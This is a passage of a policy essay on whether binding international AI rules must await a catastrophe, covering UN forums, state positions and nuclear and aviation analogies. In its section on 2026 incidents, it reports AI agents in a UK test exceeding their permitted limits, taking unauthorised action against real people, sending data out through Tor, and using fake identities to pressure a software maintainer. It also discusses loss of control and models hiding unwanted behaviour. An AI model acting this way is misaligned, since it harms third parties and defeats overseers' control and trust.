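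The comparison works better for national regulators than for the UN. Governments license aircraft and medicines, and ICAO only checks whether national aviation authorities do their job. The 1963 convention on nuclear liability protects the companies that build reactors, because only the operator has to pay. Nuclear energy also lost much trust after the accidents of 1979 and 1986. If AI follows these examples, most of the accountability will have to come from the few countries where AI companies are based, with the UN checking on those countries.

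### What prompted these steps?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. It showed millions of people what AI could do, without causing anything like a disaster. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives a rough measure of the change. Five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2022, about two months before the release. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers did.

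But much of the UN's agenda is older than ChatGPT. The weapons talks began eight years before it, and UNESCO adopted its guidelines one year before. Guterres proposed a digital compact in 2021. He had announced an advisory body on AI in June 2020, but it did not start work until eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's release therefore seems to have made an existing proposal urgent, roughly as SARS did with the health regulations.

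The effect of expert warnings is hard to separate from that of the release, because the warnings came so soon afterwards. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The following month Guterres said that the alarm was loudest among the technology's developers, and that he favoured the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. Researchers had published similar warnings for years with little effect on the UN, probably because ministers had no product they could try for themselves.

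Poorer countries' demands for access to AI explain the UN's involvement better than the warnings do. Britain responded to the warnings by holding its own safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it invited fewer than thirty countries. Most poorer countries had no seat in such meetings, and they wanted computing power and training as well as safety rules. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on widening access, which China had proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since all of them could vote on the Assembly's resolutions, but he presumably meant discussions in the smaller groups that the advisory body had counted.

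Commercial competition gave the UN a reason to act on AI, and Guterres told the Council that AI had set off an "uncontrolled race". But competition gives AI companies less reason to want UN rules than it gave airlines or carmakers, because they can sell a chatbot in most countries without international approval. Even so, in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

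The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in 2025, so the AI incidents of 2026 did not prompt them. The incidents did change what the UN discussed. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. In Bridgetown, Guterres cited recent cyberattacks, technological outages, and systems that behaved in ways their developers had not always expected. The outages are weaker evidence than the rest, because the Associated Press reported that the American government and the affected companies had found no sign that a cyberattack had caused that month's failures.

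States set up the panel and the Dialogue before any catastrophe, in response to a new capability and to forecasts, so both belong with the cases where states acted first. But they are institutions for discussing rules, and they require about as little of governments as the Vienna Convention on ozone did. Guterres's framework is closer to a response to a warning based on measurements, but it will count as one only if governments adopt it.

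It is harder to say whether the UN is acting before or after a disaster on autonomous weapons. Campaigners began asking for a ban before anyone had used such weapons in war, but they have apparently been used since. A text is now being drafted. If governments adopt it only after a massacre by autonomous drones, it will be another rule that someone proposed early and states accepted only after a disaster.

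### What governments want from the UN

The United States has changed its position the most. In March 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Under President Trump it has opposed nearly every step towards a larger UN role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he also said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

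The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the United States has not refused all cooperation. The American government apparently prefers to deal directly with China, its main rival, and to rely on companies' voluntary promises at home.

China wants the UN to be the main forum. In 2025 it also proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that development and security deserved equal weight. The UN suits China because many developing countries share its emphasis on access and each has one vote in the Assembly. China also has commercial reasons to oppose a system in which American companies and their government set the terms. That does not make its support insincere, but China has been cautious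 where UN rules could restrict its own forces. In the weapons talks it has favoured a ban in principle, but with a definition so narrow that the ban would cover few real weapons.

The European Union has supported the panel and the Dialogue, but its own AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further than anything the UN is discussing. It binds companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. France has been the most active EU member at the UN. Its foreign minister asked the Council for jointly agreed rules and a global system of AI governance. In Bridgetown, President Macron argued that before companies could enter markets, they should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety that France launched in November. The Montreal Protocol used access to trade in a similar way.

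Developing countries mostly want a say in the rules and a share of the technology. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was unusually specific. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted to make this a condition of purchase. A small country acting alone has little power to insist on such a clause, so it has good reason to negotiate jointly with other countries.

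Russia told the Council that states should decide on controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Since Russia had a veto in the Council and would soon use the consensus rule in Geneva, its position means that the UN can discuss AI but rarely restrict it.

### Is the UN the right forum?

The main argument for the UN is that it is the only body where every country is represented. An accident with a powerful AI system could harm people in countries that have no AI industry and no influence over the companies involved. These countries also have information that others need, such as how models fail in their languages. The dispute over pathogens suggests that they are more likely to provide it if they helped design the system for sharing information and get something in return.

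The argument against acting through the UN is that universal membership is of limited use if the states that matter most refuse to cooperate. Guterres says that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and that institutions created in 1945 are poorly equipped for this shift of power. Because 128 states had to reach consensus, Russia could weaken the weapons mandate. Technical knowledge is also a problem, because the AI panel has 40 part-time members, while ICAO and the IAEA employ specialists who have worked on their subjects for decades.

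Some observers and former military officials want governments to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the convention, so that a few states cannot block the rest. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines and adopted a ban in 1997. The treaty has greatly reduced the use of landmines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. This approach would work less well for the most capable AI systems. Many countries had laid landmines and could stop, whereas a treaty on advanced AI without the United States and China would cover hardly any of the companies that build these systems.

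Dividing the work between the UN and smaller groups seems more realistic than choosing one or the other. The United States and China have begun to agree on how to warn each other of an incident, and they don't need to ask 191 other governments to do so. But they cannot decide for Barbados what a company owes a bank there. The UN is better placed to settle such questions and to collect evidence that other countries will trust. It cannot inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without that government's consent, which neither had offered by late 2026.

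## Will binding international rules on AI have to wait for a catastrophe?

Some binding rules on AI probably won't have to wait for a catastrophe. The UN regulation on cars that steer themselves is binding, and no catastrophe preceded it. A duty to report serious AI incidents would also place little burden on governments, which have often accepted light duties early. Rules that limit what companies may build, or that let foreign inspectors see how they build it, would be a much heavier burden for the United States and China. The history of reactor safety suggests that such rules would need a severe shock, and COVID-19 suggests that even a shock might not be enough.

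### Prepare for a crisis or build an agency now?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect the deadlock to last until a crisis because they think it comes from conflicting interests, which better summits cannot change. The United States can already regulate its own AI companies, so it gains little from a treaty. China will not let outsiders examine its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Most other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it.

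They therefore advise governments to use the time before a crisis to draft treaties in separable parts, give national AI institutes formal crisis roles, and agree on "red lines" that would trigger a set response if crossed. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" because acting before any crisis would be better.

Their main example of a draft that was ready early is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The proposal existed for years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The example makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because an AI draft would have no comparable treaty to amend. The Kigali agreement amended the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund, expert panels and a trade ban.

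In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht is more sceptical of building institutions in advance, because governments disagree about how much AI matters and each will change its mind several times during a long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became politically important, ministers reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the act almost failed. Leicht expects narrow agreements instead, made at hurried summits after something has gone wrong, and wants short, modular proposals ready "in the drawer".

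Part of this argument is out of date. Leicht thought that diplomats were barely aware of AI, but most speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned it. This greater awareness has not changed what the large powers want, so the point about incentives still holds. The American–Chinese agreement on AI incidents is narrow, as Leicht would predict, but the two governments made it without waiting for a catastrophe.

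Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the Secretary-General's advisory body, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that waiting would itself be a failure. They want an international agency that would collect evidence, support common safety tests and incident reporting, and help governments build up their regulators. A coalition of willing countries, scientists and companies could start it, so that the United States and China could not "hold the entire process hostage". It would not license models and would be weaker than the agency with enforcement powers that the advisory body decided not to recommend in 2024.

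*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes going much further, with a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. A network of national AI institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

The proposals reviewed set the main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that now looks primitive, took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, so the strictest proposal would have covered even that model. A treaty could begin with a rough number and let its members change it, as the Montreal Protocol did. It is harder to see how institutes could order a pause based on today's tests, since rewording a prompt can noticeably change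 how a model performs.

These positions differ mainly over whether an institution without power is worth having. Before 1986, the IAEA could not compel anyone to make a reactor safer, so Leicht is probably right that an early AI agency would not restrain the large powers. But governments could finish two treaties within five months of Chernobyl because the IAEA already had guidelines and experts, so an AI agency that seems useless at first could matter a great deal later.

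### Three warnings in 2026

AI incidents are already common. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a UN-centred system as soon as possible, reports about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase must reflect greater press attention. In 1970, fewer than a hundred hijackings in nine months were enough to make governments rush to agree a treaty, so a shortage of incidents does not explain the delay in making rules on AI.

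Three events in 2026 show more clearly what is missing. The best documented happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave several models the same hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

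According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the maintainer refused, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

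The practical response was national. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. The institute resumed most of its work around 1 October. Internationally, the UN's scientific panel wrote about another incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company's platform, and the Security Council met in September to discuss AI safety, but neither step obliged laboratories to do anything.

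The second event killed people, but AI's role is disputed. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help find targets. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

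The UN's weapons talks were the obvious place for a response, but in November the countries taking part again put off the decision on binding rules. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the strike. If a person approved the target, Maven was an aid to that decision rather than an autonomous weapon.

The third event was a series of technology failures in November, which hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others, and grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that neither the government nor the companies had found evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause new failures. Guterres mentioned the outages when he proposed a framework for AI risks,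 but they did not lead to any rules.

The five conditions for a successful warning shot help to explain why these events changed so little.

| Condition | Test in July | Minab strike | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Several, but none with authority over laboratories | Weapons talks that need consensus | None for AI failures |
| Clear cause | Yes, down to the model | Disputed | No sign of an AI attack |
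| Harm across borders | Possible, but none occurred | Yes, in a war | Mainly American organisations |
| Interests in favour of a treaty | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Ready solution | Better control of tests | A draft that may not apply | None without a known cause |

The test in July came closest to meeting the conditions. Like Three Mile Island, it alarmed experts and led to reforms at home but harmed nobody abroad, and the British government could fix its own laboratory without a treaty.

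### Could investigators trace a larger disaster?

According to the comparison that produced the five conditions, a warning shot would probably not be enough for AI, partly because the cause may be hard to establish. Chernobyl's fallout could be traced to one reactor. If an AI system disrupted a power grid, investigators might have to work out whether the model was faulty, a company had used it carelessly or an attacker had misused it.

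In July the institute could identify the models because it was running them itself. It still needed a second investigation, published in October, into how far the models' failure to respect limits had contributed (AISI, 2026). Companies can also search their records. Anthropic reviewed millions of transcripts from its own and partners' tests of Claude and re-identified four incidents in which a partner's mistake had connected the model to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. But nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs a copied model on private computers.

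Countries can sometimes agree on rules before they know what caused a disaster. ICAO adopted its tracking standard without knowing what had happened to MH370, but that standard did not require anyone to accept blame. After COVID-19, each side could accuse the other because the cause was uncertain. Wilkinson and colleagues think crises are least likely to lead to good rules when their origin is contested, experts are politicised and there is someone to blame. A serious AI disaster could easily meet all three conditions, especially if the model were American and the victims Chinese, or the reverse.

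### How can a treaty keep up with AI?

Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. At that pace, training computation grows about 25-fold in 17 months, the median time from a disaster to a binding rule when someone had made a serious proposal beforehand. That median does not include the wait for the rule to enter into force, so a technical limit that suited the models of the day could be badly out of date before it took effect.

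This objection is strong against a treaty with fixed technical limits but weaker against one that regulates conduct. A duty to report an incident within a day does not depend on how a model works. The health regulations handle a similar problem by using four general questions about an outbreak instead of a list of diseases. For limits that must change, governments could use something like ICAO's procedure for updating standards, but that usually takes about two years, and some researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues want to revise the computation threshold every couple of months. A treaty would probably have to leave such revisions to a technical committee that governments trust.

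### Two rival states and a few companies

Belfield expects that international rules would need to cover only the five to ten largest companies that train the most advanced models. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Having only a handful of large CFC producers to deal with also helped the ozone negotiators.

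But DuPont expected to profit from a treaty, and AI companies have less reason to expect that. They also have far more money and technical knowledge than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. A regulator needs enough staff and computing power to check what a company tells it, though it does not need to spend as much as a company that builds data centres.

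The few companies that matter are also mostly in two rival states, each of which can ruin a treaty by staying out. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from nuclear history. The studies discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The studies also discuss the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only in the 1960s, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

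Belfield's own plan risks repeating the mistake of 1946. Under his plan, countries that did not follow the agreed rules could not import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could train the most powerful models in a joint project. China would have good reason to see this as a way to keep China behind.

AI's military and commercial value makes restraint harder still. Armies could give up blinding lasers because few depended on them, but the same AI model may write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Some of the arms control researchers in Hatz's review therefore favour limits on a few well-defined capabilities that both sides would like restricted. A ban on handing the launch of nuclear weapons to AI would be an obvious candidate. Such a treaty could be valuable, but it would leave most of the technology unrestricted.

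### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

The best-known proposal for AI is an agency modelled on the IAEA, but many of the studies in Hatz's review give reasons to doubt that it would work. Inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone can copy software in moments, and chips emit no radiation. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI has also produced no shared experience comparable to Hiroshima, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

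Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that AI is more physical than critics suggest, because it depends on chips, electricity and large buildings. They think the main lesson of the IAEA is the value of combining technical skill with political independence. In 2003, for instance, the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, although the United States was citing such weapons as a reason for war.

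Checking AI hardware may be feasible. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with a training run that the company has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which might make companies more willing to accept the check. The method would become less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models on fewer chips or across many small sites.

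The IAEA has two very different jobs. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and treaties give them the right to do so. On reactor safety, the agency mostly gives advice and organises peer reviews. People who want an IAEA for AI usually have the inspectors in mind, even when the danger they describe is closer to a reactor accident. An agency with only the IAEA's safety powers could not enter an AI laboratory without an invitation.

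ICAO may be a better model for safety, because it checks national regulators and leaves them to supervise companies. That would suit the American government, which insists on regulating its own industry. But ICAO has influence because airlines need permission to land abroad, and AI companies face no similar requirement. Governments would have to create one, perhaps through Belfield's condition for importing chips or Mottley's idea of making a "kill switch" a condition of purchase.

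A completely new agency may also be unlikely. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago can understate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies. ICAO would then deal with AI in cockpits, for example, and WHO with AI in medicine. Such rules could come fairly early, but none of these bodies would be responsible for a general-purpose model that caused harm in several fields at once.

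### Disasters that leave no chance to learn

The most serious argument against waiting is that some disasters might leave nobody able to write rules afterwards. It has three premises:

1. Governments rarely accept strict safety rules until a disaster has shown that they are needed.
2. The first disaster of some kinds could be so large that humanity never recovers. The usual example is losing control of AI systems much more capable than people.
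3. No smaller disaster would come first that showed the danger clearly and early enough.

If all three are true, waiting for a disaster means that the rules never come.

The first premise is broadly right about expensive rules, though the Montreal Protocol is an important exception. Experts disagree about the second. Some believe that a loss of control could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", while others consider this unlikely or far off, according to an international scientific report quoted by Scholefield and colleagues. The premise requires only that such an outcome be plausible enough to take seriously, even if it is improbable.

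The argument depends on its third premise, which is the weakest. Dangerous technologies have usually caused small accidents before large ones, and AI seems to be doing the same. In July 2026 a model deceived a real person to further a goal nobody had approved, but caused no damage. If many such incidents occur, people will have a chance to learn from them.

However, people have to recognise a warning as one. The faults in the Soviet reactor design had appeared at Leningrad and Ignalina before they contributed to Chernobyl, and nobody corrected them. A contained incident can even reassure people, because the safeguards appear to have worked. Unlike reactors, AI models might become better at hiding unwanted behaviour as they become more capable, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows.

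Backovsky and Bryson respond to a related complaint, that nuclear governance has developed only through crises. They agree that governments cannot wait twelve years to control AI, but they deny that nuclear rules came solely from errors, and they argue that learning from a mistake should not be seen as a poor outcome. Their reply is good when the mistake is survivable, but it does not answer the argument about unsurvivable disasters.

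A calculation shows why the size of the loss matters. Suppose, as in the earlier case for waiting, that a danger has an even chance of being real and that a rule to prevent it costs 10. If the danger is real, waiting also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000, an expected loss of 100. With the 10 for adopting the rule later, the total is 110. The average cost of waiting is half that, or 55, compared with 10 for acting now.

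One objection is that multiplying a small, uncertain probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any policy. The calculation also assumes that the rule works, but a badly designed treaty might drive the most dangerous research into secret military laboratories and leave everyone worse off. The argument is therefore more convincing for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reporting and monitoring, than for a permanent ban. It also gives a reason not to put off safety research. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the atomic bomb's development is in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even that wartime project. A leading AI laboratory could not count on keeping its discoveries secret long enough to make them safe before a rival caught up.

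### How a crisis could make things worse

A frightening event does not always lead governments to cooperate. The atomic bombings of 1945 showed how dangerous nuclear weapons were, and for a few years great powers seriously discussed giving the technology to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed because of secrecy, mistrust and the start of the Cold War, and an arms race followed.

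AI could follow the same course. If an AI system crippled a country's banks, other governments would learn that such an attack was possible, and some would want the ability for themselves. Governments might also classify the evidence, so that researchers elsewhere could not learn from it. In one model of technology races in Hatz's review, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can backfire if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

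Governments that cooperate may still write bad rules if they hurry. Leicht cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators set aside expert advice because voters wanted Germany punished. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the later disaster, but sidelining experts is a real risk. A hurried AI agreement between the United States and China could also leave other countries with as little say as poorer countries had in the banking rules made after 2008.

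Rules written in alarm also tend to address whatever has just happened. After a disaster with an openly available model, for example, governments might ban the release of model weights and do little about companies with more capable secret models. Emergency powers are another danger. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to be able to demand data and restrict AI systems quickly in a crisis, but only under conditions defined beforehand and with oversight by courts. Those limits are much easier to agree on before an emergency.

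### What governments could prepare

Incident reporting is the most promising place to start. Wider reporting of United's near miss could have prevented the TWA crash of 1974. AISI published its account of the July incident a week after discovering it, but no treaty required it to. A company that found something similar in its own records would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, as nuclear companies did in the 1970s.

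Hatz's review includes advice to decide in advance which events are reportable. Otherwise, each laboratory will make that judgement when it has most to lose from reporting. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymous or combined reports where companies fear revealing secrets to competitors. A confidential system like NASA's would probably bring in more reports of near misses. There should also be a binding duty to report serious incidents, because those are the ones companies and governments most want to hide.

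Draft treaties are worth writing too. Wilkinson and colleagues think a useful draft needs a settled core of duties and definitions, parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and enforcement through bodies that already exist. The nuclear guidelines of 1985, written with neighbouring countries in mind, did not fit an accident like Chernobyl. People drafting AI treaties could test them against several imagined disasters, including one in which nobody knows which model was responsible. Recording which clauses governments reject, and why, would help negotiators see after a disaster which objections no longer hold.

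Some preparation is more practical. Companies can build ways to shut down a system quickly, and governments can agree in advance on whom to call. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated.

A technical body that both the United States and China accept is the hardest thing to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the network of national AI institutes a crisis role, because its members already test models together and have agreements with leading companies. But Belfield lists only the United States and its partners as founding members, not China. China supports the UN's scientific panel, but the United States voted against the panel's membership. By contrast, the Soviet Union had belonged to the IAEA for almost thirty years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and its experts could explain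 the accident to colleagues they already knew.

Scientists from the United States and China have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which could be the start of such a relationship. Countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could offer neutral meeting places and people to examine the evidence. Without such arrangements, the first investigators of a large AI disaster will probably come from one side, and the other will have an easy reason to reject their findings.
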